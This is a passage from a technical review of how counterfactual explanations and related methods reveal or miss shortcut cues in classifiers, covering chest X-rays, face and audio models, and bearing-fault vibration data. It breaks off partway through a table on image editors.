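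Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using dog-breed classifiers, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants who had not been told about possible spurious cues gave the spurious models a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with each type of explanation, so the explanations made them a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. Among participants who had been told, only those shown concept activation explanations gave a median rating below 3.

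These ratings may understate what people noticed. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in pilot studies for another experiment considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

Counterfactuals might reveal visible cues better than heat maps, which can highlight only what is already in an image. A counterfactual can add a hospital tag to an image without one. Blur would probably still be difficult to spot, because the viewer would have to notice a slightly softer background and realise that it mattered.

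### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret. In one of their tests, heat maps of pure noise had a K-SSD of 0.97, close to the perfect score of 1.00. The result seems to depend on how researchers apply SSIM, since Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity close to zero for two images of random noise.

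Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing the human user with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the explained model relies on a spurious cue. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 models with the cue and 100 without it. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

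The models classified simple computer-generated shapes. Heat maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on the dSprites dataset, depending on the planted cue, and between 0.99 and 1.00 on the 3dshapes dataset. The 3dshapes score was at least 0.98 even for images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the class associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of a shortcut in those maps.

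This result shows that an explanation can contain evidence of a shortcut that people cannot see. It does not provide a way to find an unsuspected cue, because the second classifier learned from models with the same planted cue it later had to detect. A developer who does not know the cue cannot build that training set. Like Adebayo and colleagues, the researchers did not test counterfactuals.

### Counterfactuals compared with simple examples

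Sixt and colleagues compared counterfactuals with a much simpler method. They created pictures of two abstract animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has them moved outwards. In ambiguous cases, where the legs were near the middle, Stretchies were more likely to be red and Peekies blue. Block shape was also associated with the type of animal, but not in the ambiguous cases. Background colour and posture were unrelated to type.

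The researchers trained a classifier that was 96.7% accurate, then changed one attribute at a time to find out which attributes it used. Changing the animal's legs flipped 41.7% of predictions, compared with 7.1% for its colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for the background. Changes to the legs, colour and block shape moved the classifier's score in a consistent direction, while changes to the background moved it almost at random.

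The researchers randomly assigned 240 people to one of three groups. The baseline group saw ordinary pictures, sorted by how confidently the classifier had labelled them. The second group saw rows of counterfactuals in which an animal gradually changed from one type to the other. The third group saw concept-based explanations, which highlighted parts of the pictures. Everyone then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

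After excluding people who misunderstood the task or copied and pasted their answers, the researchers analysed 192 responses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the first two groups.

| Attribute | Relevant to the classifier? | Baseline | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Animal colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% |
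| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

Counterfactuals and the baseline did not differ significantly overall (*P* = 0.441). The concept-based explanations did far worse, with about 32% correct, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Counterfactuals helped people find the colour cue, which was the hardest to see in the sorted pictures. But they also led more people to believe that the classifier used the background. The differences for legs, colour and background were all statistically significant, although the researchers had not planned these comparisons.

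The background error came from a small flaw in the counterfactuals. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background colour shifted by an average of 0.045, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Twenty-one people noticed the shift, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. A developer who made the same mistake with an X-ray could spend time investigating a harmless cue.

Some participants also assumed that a relevant attribute had to match the prediction every time. They saw both red and blue examples of each animal and concluded that colour did not matter. Most of them missed the colour cue. Someone looking for a hospital's marker could make the same error after finding it on a few healthy patients' X-rays.

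These participants had an easier task than a developer looking for an unknown cue, because the researchers gave them a list of five attributes to consider. They had also watched training videos about the animals and the explanations. Without the list, they might have missed more cues.

### Using other classifiers to name the change

Software could do some of the naming. The earlier experiment with dots on X-rays used a dot detector to check whether counterfactuals had changed the planted cue. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, extend this idea to many detectors by generating a counterfactual for one classifier and checking whether it also changes the predictions of others.

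The method uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a list of numbers *z* and then reconstruct it. It moves these numbers in the direction that lowers the prediction of the classifier under test, *f*_b:

*z*_λ = *z* − λ ∂*f*_b/∂*z*

It increases λ until the prediction has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again. If *x* is the reconstructed original and *x*′ is the reconstructed counterfactual, the effect on another classifier *f*₁ is

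relative change = (*f*₁(*x*′) − *f*₁(*x*)) / (*f*_b(*x*′) − *f*_b(*x*))

A relative change near 1 means that both predictions moved in the same direction by about the same amount. A value near 0 means that the second prediction hardly moved, and a negative value means that the two moved in opposite directions. For example, if the prediction for "smiling" falls by 0.60 and the prediction for "arched eyebrows" falls by 0.58, the relative change is 0.97.

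Cohen and colleagues obtained this value when they planted a cue by adding 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow classifier to a smile classifier. With the original smile classifier, the relative change for the same photograph was only 0.01. The method can therefore detect a strong planted cue, but this is only one example.

The researchers applied the method to existing classifiers for 40 facial attributes. Counterfactuals for "pointy nose" also changed the prediction for "arched eyebrows", which the researchers considered a likely spurious correlation. The effects of the counterfactuals also differed from the correlations in the labels. "Male" and "big nose" often occurred together in the labels, but counterfactuals for one had little effect on the other. Counterfactuals showed a strong effect between "pointy nose" and "smiling", although the two were only weakly correlated in the labels.

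However, the 40 classifiers shared all but their final layers, which may be why some of their predictions moved together. Ideally, a developer would use detectors trained separately and on different data. If a pneumonia classifier and a pacemaker detector both respond to the same text marker, their predictions will move together even if the pneumonia classifier doesn't rely on pacemakers.

The researchers also tested classifiers that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, using a dataset in which the background is a spurious cue. The relative change in a classifier that detects water backgrounds was 0.35 for an ordinary bird classifier (AUROC 0.69) and 0.25 for one trained with Group-DRO (AUROC 0.92). The measure ranked the two correctly but, as with a targeted test, a single classifier's score is hard to interpret.

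A hospital could use this method with detectors for pacemakers, drains, text markers and the direction of the X-ray beam. It would not have to guess which of these cues a model relied on, but it could not identify a cue for which it had no detector. The autoencoder must also be able to change the cue. Cohen and colleagues tested the method only on faces and birds.

### Scoring how well an editor reveals correlations

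Researchers often rate an editor more highly the fewer attributes it changes. *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2022) points out that this can reward an editor for hiding a spurious correlation. If a smile classifier also uses make-up, a counterfactual that reveals this has to change both the smile and the make-up, so it scores worse than one that changes only the smile.

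They propose a score called Correlation Difference:

CD = Σₐ |*c*_qa − *c*ᴹ_qa|

Here *c*_qa is the correlation in the dataset's labels between the attribute being explained, *q*, and another attribute, *a*. The second term, *c*ᴹ_qa, is the correlation between the editor's changes to those two attributes, as measured by a separate network. If smiling and make-up have a correlation of 0.3 in the labels and 0.1 in the edits, the pair adds 0.2 to the total, and a lower total is better.

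Jeanneret and colleagues compared their own editor, DiME, with an older one, DiVE. DiME changed fewer attributes on average (3.72 against 4.63), but the two had almost the same Correlation Difference (2.30 against 2.36), so DiME was not much better at revealing correlations.

Correlation Difference assumes that a classifier uses every correlation in the data as strongly as it appears in the labels. Cohen and colleagues' results for "male" and "big nose" suggest this is often false. An editor that correctly leaves an unused attribute alone would then score worse. The score also rates the editor rather than the classifier, so a hospital cannot use it to check whether a particular model has a shortcut.

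### Describing cues in words

Language models can name cues without a fixed list of detectors. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, September 2026) tested this, without counterfactuals, on classifiers for everyday sounds. The method silences short parts of a recording to find which ones affect the prediction, and keeps the most important tenth. Six audio-language models then describe what remains. A text model looks for ideas that recur across 30 recordings of one class but not in the other classes. The method keeps the ideas on which at least three of the six audio-language models agree.

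The researchers built five training sets in which a target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. They also built five comparison sets without the second sound. Four of the five models trained on paired sounds did significantly worse when the second sound was absent, so they had learned a shortcut. The fifth model, trained on dog sounds paired with ticking clocks, had not learned one.

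| Target sound | Accompanying sound | Shortcut learned? | Related description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | Yes | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | Yes | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | Yes | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | Yes | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog | Clock | No | None |

The method clearly named three of the four shortcuts. For the fourth, wind, it gave "Continuous Sound", which is too vague to identify the cue, although someone could work it out by listening to the recordings. The method did not name the accompanying sound for the dog model or any of the five comparison models, so it raised no false alarms about the planted cues.

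It did produce other descriptions that a developer would have to check, including "Beep" and "Explosion" for the comparison model of applause. Bolaños and colleagues think that the beep came from music that the method had cut off abruptly, and that the audio-language models mislabeled dense applause as an explosion. "Crowd Noise" also appeared, and 21 of the 30 applause recordings had labels related to crowds. A person still has to decide whether this is another shortcut that nobody had planted or just part of what applause sounds like.

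### Mistaking a model's cues for causes

Someone who correctly identifies the cue can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. People often use counterfactuals to talk about causes, as in "if she had not smoked, she would not have become ill," so they may read a counterfactual about a model as a claim about the world.

*Can Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems' Predictions Skew Lay Users' Causal Intuitions About the World?* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) reports two experiments with 364 participants in total. In the first, people who saw counterfactual explanations of a system's predictions became more likely to believe that the features it used were causes in the real world. In the second, a warning that such systems capture correlations, not necessarily causes, reduced the effect.

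Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, argue that explanations of ordinary prediction models describe the patterns a model has learned and should not be read as causal. They demonstrate this with simulated hospital patients, in whom diabetes causes kidney disease and leads doctors to prescribe insulin, but insulin has no effect on kidney disease. They trained a model whose inputs included insulin use but not diabetes. It had an AUROC of 0.80, and insulin use was its most important input.

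Carriero and colleagues used SHAP, but the same problem would arise with a counterfactual. "Without an insulin prescription, the predicted risk would have been lower" could be true of the model, but a patient who took it as medical advice and stopped using insulin could become seriously ill.

Developers and doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject a useful cue because it looks medically wrong. In the simulation, older people were more likely to develop kidney disease, but the model gave them a lower risk because age and kidney disease both made people more likely to be in hospital. Younger patients had fewer other reasons to be there, so a larger share of them had kidney disease. A doctor who saw a counterfactual in which making a patient older lowered the predicted risk might conclude that the model was faulty. The pattern would be correct for patients in similar hospitals,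 but it would become a shortcut if a family doctor used the model on the general population, where older people have the higher risk.

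## Counterfactual explanations for machine sensor data

Two versions of a vibration signal both look like dense scribbles, so they are much harder to compare than two X-rays, where anyone can see that a pacemaker has disappeared. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change sensor signals so that people can describe the changes in words. They have done much less to check whether the resulting explanations reveal shortcuts.

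### Choosing what to change

The sensors on Paderborn University's bearing rig take 64,000 readings a second. A counterfactual search can treat every reading as a separate feature and adjust thousands of them slightly, but an engineer would learn little from the result. Decker and colleagues (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, had the same problem with feature attribution. They coloured each reading in a vibration signal by its importance to a neural network, and could hardly see any pattern that explained how the network had detected the fault. A single reading also means little by itself, because a value of 0.3 could belong to a slow swing or a sharp knock, depending on the readings around it.

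One alternative is to replace a subsequence, a run of consecutive readings. Native Guide takes the replacement from the "nearest unlike neighbour", the most similar training example from another class. The engineer then has one stretch of signal to inspect. This works well for a brief event, but a damaged bearing knocks throughout the recording. *IMFACT* (Schlegel, Rakuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Native Guide changed 59% of the readings on average when applied to a bearing classifier.

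Their own method, IMFACT, changes frequency components. It splits a signal into oscillations, from fastest to slowest, and replaces them one at a time with those of the nearest unlike neighbour until the prediction flips. Each replacement affects the whole recording but counts as one change. However, IMFACT derives the oscillations from each signal separately, so the third oscillation in one recording may have a different physical origin from the third in another.

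A search can also change named properties of the signal, such as its overall size or its drift over time. People without training in signal processing can understand an explanation like "the model would have predicted 'sit' if the movement had been smaller". But a change in one of these properties can have several physical causes. A vibration signal might be larger because of a crack, a heavier load or a loose sensor.

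*Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) points out that on machines with many sensors, an unrestricted search often changes every signal a little, which obscures the one that matters. The paper's anomaly detector compresses the signals and tries to reconstruct them, and the search is allowed to change only those with the largest reconstruction errors. This gives engineers a shorter list of sensors, but it leaves out any that affect the detector in a less obvious way.

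### How ConceptCF works

Jutte and colleagues call the properties that their method changes "concepts". Their main version of ConceptCF splits a signal into six:

signal = trend × time + bias + scale × (low frequencies + variance × high frequencies)

Trend is the slope of a straight line through the signal, bias is its average level, and scale is its maximum amplitude, each a single number. The other three are sequences: the slow oscillations, the rapid oscillations, and a moving variance that tracks the strength of the rapid ones over time. Combining all six gives back the original signal, so the method can change one concept and still produce a complete signal. Jutte and colleagues also tested two versions that split the signal into frequency components.

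The search tries to make this total as small as possible:

0.4 × (1 − *p*) + 0.6 × *D* + 0.4 × *S* + 0.2 × *R*

Here *p* is the model's probability for the new prediction, and *D* is the average change per reading, relative to how much that reading usually varies. *S* is the share of concepts changed. *R* measures plausibility by how much worse an autoencoder reconstructs the changed signal than the original. If the prediction stays the same, the search adds a penalty of 100, which outweighs all the other terms.

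The share of concepts changed goes up in jumps, so a search that follows gradients cannot reduce it. ConceptCF uses a genetic algorithm instead:

1. It makes 50 copies of the nearest unlike neighbour and randomly alters all but one of them.
2. It selects ten of the better candidates as parents and combines their concepts to make new candidates.
3. It alters each concept in the new candidates with a probability of 20%. A single number receives random noise, and a sequence gives way to a similar one from the training data. Some concepts also return to their values in the original signal.
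4. It keeps the two best candidates and repeats the process for up to 100 generations.

The search always ends with a counterfactual that changes the prediction, because the first generation includes an unaltered example of another class and each later generation keeps the best candidates.

### ConceptCF's claim and its evidence

Jutte and colleagues compared ConceptCF with five other methods on five datasets, using up to 100 test signals from each. ConceptCF tied for first on proximity and sparsity and came second on confidence and plausibility. On recordings of human movement, it changed fewer than two of the six concepts on average (29%).

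The sparsity scores are not directly comparable, because ConceptCF counts concepts, Native Guide counts subsequences and some of the other methods count single readings. Changing the scale alters nearly every reading in a signal, but ConceptCF counts it as changing one concept out of six. A good ConceptCF score therefore means that the explanation is short, not that the signal has changed little. In Jutte and colleagues' results, a method called TSEvo changed a smaller share than ConceptCF on two of the five datasets, although they write that ConceptCF had the best sparsity on all five.

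None of this tests the paper's motivating claim about spurious correlations. The datasets contain human movements, heartbeats, measurements of coffee and artificial shapes, but no data from machines that need maintenance. Nobody planted a spurious cue, so there was no known shortcut for the explanations to reveal. As in the experiment with dots on X-rays, a classifier that had learned a shortcut could have produced equally good scores.

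In the paper's example, ConceptCF changed a prediction from "walk" to "sit" by reducing the scale of the movement and shifting the bias, which reflects the sensor's orientation. If the participants carried the sensor in a trouser pocket, its orientation would change when they sat down. The same cue could fail for someone who carries it in a bag. The counterfactual correctly shows that orientation affects the classifier's prediction, but judging whether the cue is reliable requires knowing how people will carry the sensor.

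Jutte and colleagues leave user evaluation to future work but argue that named concepts make the explanations understandable by design. This argument is reasonable for "scale" and "bias" but less convincing for the sequences, where the explanation may only be that one pattern of high frequencies replaced another.

### Tests on bearings, engines and trucks

Other researchers have generated counterfactuals for maintenance models, but they have not tested whether these expose a known shortcut either.

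Schlegel and colleagues applied IMFACT to 50 recordings of a drive system with healthy or faulty bearings, and it flipped every prediction. They also measured how far each counterfactual was from the original, whether its readings stayed within the usual range, how well the signal kept its structure over time, and how long the search took. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that the classifier uses the replaced oscillations.

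Their classifier had an F1 score of 0.99 on the dataset's standard test set. If that test set contains bearings from the training set, the classifier could have achieved part of this score by recognizing individual bearings, a problem that bearing-wise splitting addresses. IMFACT could not easily reveal this, because the recordings appear to come from the Paderborn collection, where each bearing is either healthy or damaged throughout. A "healthy" replacement for part of a faulty signal therefore always comes from a different bearing and carries that bearing's individual characteristics. If the prediction changes, the cause could be the removal of the fault or the change of bearing. ConceptCF would have the same difficulty with these data, because it also borrows sequences from training examples.

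In *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities*, Alavi, Shojaeinasab and colleagues (2026) aimed to generate ambiguous signals, to which a classifier assigns a fault probability of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, because such signals are rare in real data. They compared a direct search similar to that of Wachter and colleagues with PR-GAN, a generative network trained to edit real signals. The direct search missed the target probability by 0.005 to 0.008 on average, compared with 0.046 to 0.059 for PR-GAN.

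These results show how well each method controls the classifier's predictions, but not whether the new signals resemble those from a slightly damaged bearing. Alavi and colleagues measured realism by how close each signal stayed to the original, and they note that a method that changed nothing would score perfectly. They also warn that some signals may change the prediction because the classifier is sensitive to small disturbances. They leave checking the bearing's characteristic fault frequencies to future work, although this check would be the most useful one for finding a shortcut.

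Two other studies concern remaining useful life, the time until a machine is likely to fail. In *Counterfactual explanations for remaining useful life estimation within a Bayesian framework*, Andringa, Baptista and Santos (2025) trained a neural network on data from simulated jet engines. The network received 14 sensor measurements from each of 30 operating cycles, and DiCE searched for changes to these measurements that would raise or lower the predicted life by ten cycles. Andringa and colleagues present such changes as a guide to maintenance. In one of their examples, a repair raises a temperature by 1°F, and the counterfactual shows that this has extended the engine's life by 30 cycles.

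That conclusion treats a change in the model's input as a change in the real world. Andringa and colleagues recognise this problem later in the paper. They write that if poor lubrication makes an engine run hot, an expert would know to correct the lubrication, because the temperature is only a symptom.

They also removed the cycle number from the data before training, to prevent overfitting. With it, the network might have predicted failure largely from an engine's age. A convenient test of the explanations would have been to train a second network with the cycle number included and check whether DiCE's counterfactuals changed that number.

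*SurvCF(t)* (Karazian, Papapetrou and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that looks for small changes in a machine's recent operation that would lengthen its predicted life by a chosen percentage. The paper uses simulated jet engines and data from more than 33,000 Scania trucks. For one truck, changing three of eight activity counters raised the predicted life from 77 to 97 cycles. The search often failed on the truck data. It reached a target of 5% longer life in 38% of cases and a target of 50% in 15%.

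Karazian and colleagues treat the changes as possible advice to operators, so their method alters only features that an operator could control. This restriction is sensible for advice but can hide a shortcut. For example, one of the model's inputs is the time since the truck's previous data readout. If trucks with problems have their data read more often, the model could use this interval to predict failure. The search can change only eight counters, and the interval isn't one of them, so it would never appear in an explanation, however much the model relied on it.

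### The frequency of a bearing fault

Bearings offer something that most diagnostic problems lack, which is a formula for where a real sign of damage should appear. In a typical ball bearing, the inner ring turns with the shaft, the outer ring stays still, and the balls roll between them. If the outer ring has a crack in its race, the track on which the balls run, every passing ball strikes it. The number of strikes per second is the ball pass frequency of the outer race, or BPFO:

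BPFO = (*n*/2) × *f*ᵣ × (1 − (*d*/*D*) cos φ)

Here *n* is the number of balls, *f*ᵣ is the number of shaft rotations per second, *d* is the diameter of a ball and *D* is the diameter of the circle through the centres of the balls. The angle at which the balls press on the rings is φ, which is zero in the simplest case.

The formula follows from how a ball rolls. One side of the ball touches a moving ring and the other touches a stationary one, so its centre moves at half the speed of the moving surface. With φ = 0, that surface has a diameter of *D* − *d*. The balls therefore circle the shaft (*f*ᵣ/2) × (1 − *d*/*D*) times per second, and *n* balls pass the crack each time round.

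The common 6205 bearing has nine balls with a diameter of about 7.8 mm. Its inner and outer diameters are 25 mm and 52 mm, so *D* is roughly halfway between them, at 38.5 mm. At 1,797 revolutions per minute, the shaft turns 29.95 times per second, which gives

BPFO ≈ 4.5 × 29.95 × (1 − 7.8/38.5) ≈ 107.5 Hz

This frequency may not stand out in an ordinary spectrum of the vibration. Each strike makes the bearing and its surroundings ring briefly at a much higher frequency, called a resonance, which depends on the machine's structure. If the resonance is at 3,000 Hz, the sensor records 107.5 bursts of 3,000 Hz vibration per second. Engineers trace the rise and fall of these bursts, known as the envelope, and calculate its spectrum. An outer-race fault should then produce peaks at about 107.5 Hz and its harmonics (multiples such as 215 Hz and 322 Hz), though the peaks can be up to 2% away from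 the calculated values.

### What to look for in a bearing counterfactual

Suppose a classifier reports an outer-race fault, and a counterfactual changes its prediction to "healthy". If the counterfactual weakens the envelope peaks at 107.5 Hz and its harmonics, the classifier probably detects the rolling elements striking the defect. If the counterfactual instead lowers a steady vibration at 3,000 Hz without changing the timing of the strikes, the classifier may have learned a vibration specific to one test rig.

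The developer has to distinguish these two changes, which is difficult because the bursts themselves consist of vibration near 3,000 Hz. Removing all of that vibration would also remove the evidence of the fault. One version of ConceptCF divides the spectrum into bands that get wider at higher frequencies. For a one-second recording, its 21st band would run from about 2,870 to 3,310 Hz. That band would contain both the rig's resonance and the nearby frequencies that carry the rhythm of the strikes, so if the band changed, the developer couldn't tell which of the two had changed.

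The main version of ConceptCF might do better because its moving variance behaves much like an envelope. An engineer would still need to calculate the spectrum of the variance before and after the change and check whether the peak at 107.5 Hz had shrunk, because knowing only that the variance changed would not be enough.

Classifiers can also be tested at different motor speeds. A description of the *Case Western Reserve University bearing dataset* lists speeds from 1,797 down to 1,720 revolutions per minute, depending on the load. Over this range, the ball pass frequency of the outer race (BPFO) for a 6205 bearing falls from 107.5 to 102.9 Hz, while the rig's resonant frequencies stay roughly the same. If a classifier uses the BPFO to detect the fault, its counterfactuals should alter a different envelope frequency at each speed.

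Short recordings make these checks impossible. Distinguishing 107.5 Hz from 102.9 Hz takes about 1/(107.5 − 102.9) ≈ 0.22 seconds of data. Alavi and colleagues used segments of 256 readings, which last only 0.021 seconds at 12,000 readings per second, the lower of the two rates in the Case Western data. Such a segment contains about two strikes. A classifier could detect that they are sharp, but the segment is too short to determine their rate precisely, whether with the classifier or a counterfactual.

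### What bearing classifiers have learned

Feature attribution provides evidence about which frequencies bearing classifiers use. In *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues, several of them from the bearing manufacturer SKF, studied networks that classify spectrograms, which show how the frequencies in a signal change over time. Removing the timing information hardly worsened the results. The networks had instead learned the average strength of each frequency. The researchers concluded that the networks relied more on features specific to the test setup, such as how strongly it responds to each frequency, than on general signs of bearing damage.

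A network that depended on the rhythm of the strikes should have done much worse without the timing information, provided the spectrograms were detailed enough to show separate strikes. The conclusion about the test setup is less certain, because real damage can also strengthen some frequencies on average. Testing the same networks on a second rig would help to separate the two explanations.

Decker and colleagues measured how closely three networks agreed with engineering knowledge. They placed a mathematical conversion in front of each network so that attribution methods would score frequencies in the envelope spectrum instead of individual readings. They then calculated the share of total attribution that fell within 2% of the BPFO or one of its first ten harmonics.

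The networks had been trained on healthy bearings and bearings with artificial damage, all at one speed. Decker and colleagues tested them on real damage, first at the same speed and then at a new one. They compared the networks with a simple rule that reports a fault if enough of the envelope's energy is at the BPFO and its harmonics, with its threshold tuned separately for each dataset. In the table, recall is the share of faults found, and precision is the share of fault reports that were correct.

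| Model | Precision, same speed | Recall, same speed | Precision, new speed | Recall, new speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| LSTM (recurrent network) | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Fully connected network | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Envelope rule | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

For faults that the envelope rule could detect, the convolutional network agreed best with engineering knowledge, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. The networks ranked in the same order by recall on real damage. This suggests that checking for the BPFO can help a developer choose between models before testing them on real faults. But with only three networks, the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

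All three networks found far fewer faults at the new speed, including the one that agreed best with the engineers. Training at one speed may explain this. If the BPFO is always 107.5 Hz in the training data, training does not teach the network that this frequency falls when the shaft slows down. Even if a counterfactual at the training speed changes exactly the right frequency, the network could still fail at another speed.

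For faults that the envelope rule missed, much less of the attribution fell on the BPFO and its harmonics, so the networks must have used something else. It could have been a shortcut or a real sign of damage that the rule overlooks, and the attributions do not show which.

The same conversion could make counterfactuals more informative. It is reversible, as ConceptCF requires, so a search could alter peaks in the envelope spectrum and then rebuild the signal. An explanation might be that the model would have classified the bearing as healthy if the strikes at 107.5 Hz had been weaker. An engineer could check this explanation against the formula.

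### Cues spread across the spectrum

The average frequency profiles that Liefstingh and colleagues found are a problem for methods that favour short explanations. A bearing or rig may differ slightly from others at many frequencies, so a model can recognise it without relying heavily on any one of them.

Suppose a classifier's log-odds of a fault are a constant plus

1.0 × fault peak + 0.2 × (*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*₂₀)

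The fault peak is the strength of the BPFO in the envelope, and the 20 values of *b* are the average levels of 20 frequency bands that together identify the bearing. All the features have the same spread. If a recording's log-odds are 1.5 above the threshold, the search can flip the prediction by lowering the fault peak by 1.5. Changing only the bands would require a total change of 7.5. The closest counterfactual therefore changes only the fault peak, and the classifier looks sound. But on a new bearing where each band is one unit lower, the log-odds would fall by 4.0, enough to hide a serious fault.

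A targeted test can change all the bands together. The developer takes recordings from two bearings with the same fault and filters one to match the other's average spectrum. This changes how the bearing and rig sound but largely preserves the rhythm of the strikes. If the prediction changes substantially, the classifier depends on the average spectrum. The University of Ottawa data allow the opposite comparison, between recordings of the same bearing before and after damage. Before trusting either test, the developer should try it on a classifier trained on data with a planted cue, such as a faint constant tone added to every faulty recording.

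Testing some suspected cues requires new recordings. According to *Apparatus & Procedures*, Case Western Reserve University used SKF bearings for faults up to 0.021 inches across and equivalent bearings from another manufacturer, NTN, for faults of 0.028 and 0.040 inches. A model trained to estimate fault size could therefore learn to tell the two makes apart. The developer could not test this by swapping spectra between SKF and NTN bearings with the same fault size, because the dataset contains no such pair.

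## How edited inputs give misleading results

An edited input tests for a shortcut only if the edit changes the suspected cue and nothing else that affects the model. Otherwise a sound model may seem to rely on the cue, or the developer may miss a shortcut that the model has. This can happen when the change is meaningless, the edited input resembles nothing in the training data, the editor changes the cue and the disease together, or a little noise reverses the result.

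### Changes too small to see

An algorithm that searches for the closest counterfactual to an X-ray may return an image that looks identical to the original. Such an image is probably an adversarial example, an input with a slight change that makes a model give a wrong answer.

Suppose a simple classifier calculates the log-odds of disease by multiplying each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image by a weight and adding up the results. Every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and brightness runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. Changing each pixel by one step, in whichever direction lowers the log-odds, gives a total change of

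50,176 × 0.01 × (1/255) ≈ 1.97

This would cut a predicted risk of 86% to 46%, and nobody could see the difference.

The search for the closest counterfactual can also produce an adversarial example, which Wachter and colleagues describe as "a counterfactual by a different name". *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) also considers the two formally equivalent, but argues that they differ in meaning because people can describe a change in income in words but not a change in thousands of pixels. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular algorithms for the two are equivalent.

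Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two are different because only adversarial examples must be misclassified. If a classifier of handwritten digits were always right, a search could still turn a 3 into a similar-looking 9, which would be a counterfactual, but no adversarial example could exist.

This definition does not separate meaningless changes from shortcuts. If erasing a small marker makes a model classify a patient with pneumonia as healthy, the edited image also counts as adversarial, because it is close to the original and misclassified. The developer needs to know whether the change involves a property that real images have. Even an invisible change may involve one. Researchers dispute why adversarial examples exist, but one explanation that Freiesleben reviews is that they exploit faint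 patterns that predict the label in the training data. On X-rays, such a pattern could be noise from one hospital's scanner, which would be a shortcut.

Counterfactual searches on images often end in adversarial examples because the training images fill only a tiny part of pixel space, and images from different classes lie far apart. The closest image with a different prediction is therefore probably in a region without training data, where the model's predictions are unreliable. This is less of a problem for tables with a few meaningful columns, partly because a sparse change leaves most of the natural relationships between columns intact.

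When an open-ended search errs, it is likely to miss a shortcut, because tiny changes across the whole image can count as a smaller edit than erasing the marker. A targeted test can also miss a shortcut if the editor follows the gradient of a marker detector, since the edit may lower the detector's score without removing the marker.

One control is to train a second classifier to imitate the first and test it on the same edited images. An edit that exploits one network's parameters often fails on another, whereas erasing a marker should affect both. The second classifier has to learn from the first or from the same data, because otherwise it may not use the same shortcut.

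### Inputs with no connection to the training data

*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) measures how often counterfactuals lack support from real examples. It calls a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without the model's prediction changing along the way. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region where the model makes the same prediction throughout, but which contains no correctly classified training example.

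For each test case, the researchers sampled points no farther away than the nearest correctly classified training example of the other class. They grouped the points that received the other prediction and counted a group as unjustified if no chain of closely spaced points linked it to training data. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, 63% of cases in a housing dataset and 81% in a dataset on reoffending had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. In the reoffending data, an average of 27% of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified. A different type of model reduced the housing figure from 63% to 29%, and logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals by design.

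This check is a poor safeguard for images. Laugel and colleagues designed it for tables with few columns, and their early experiments suggested that adversarial examples pass it.

Targeted tests can also produce inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a developer covers an X-ray marker with a black rectangle, and the predicted risk falls by 0.20. If no training image contained a black rectangle, the rectangle itself may have caused the drop, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the model relies on the marker. The developer could also miss a real shortcut, if the rectangle raised the predicted risk by as much as losing the marker lowered it.

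Covering an area of the same size elsewhere helps separate the two effects. If that lowers the risk by 0.18, the marker explains little of the original fall. DeGrave and colleagues' comparison of swapped markers with swapped random patches served the same purpose.

### Editors that change the cue and the disease together

Image-editing models are usually trained on hospital data, often the same data as the classifier. Editing one finding may therefore also change another that tends to occur with it, as happened with edema and enlarged hearts in RoentMod.

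*Beyond Target Scores* (Zhou, 2026) measured this problem by adding pleural effusion to 240 real chest X-rays in 20 gradual steps. A classifier scored each image for effusion and for 14 other findings that should have stayed the same, including edema, an enlarged heart and medical devices. In the table, trend is the rank correlation between the step number and the effusion score, and drift is the average change in the scores for the other 14 findings.

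| Editor | Trend | Median drift | 90th percentile of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
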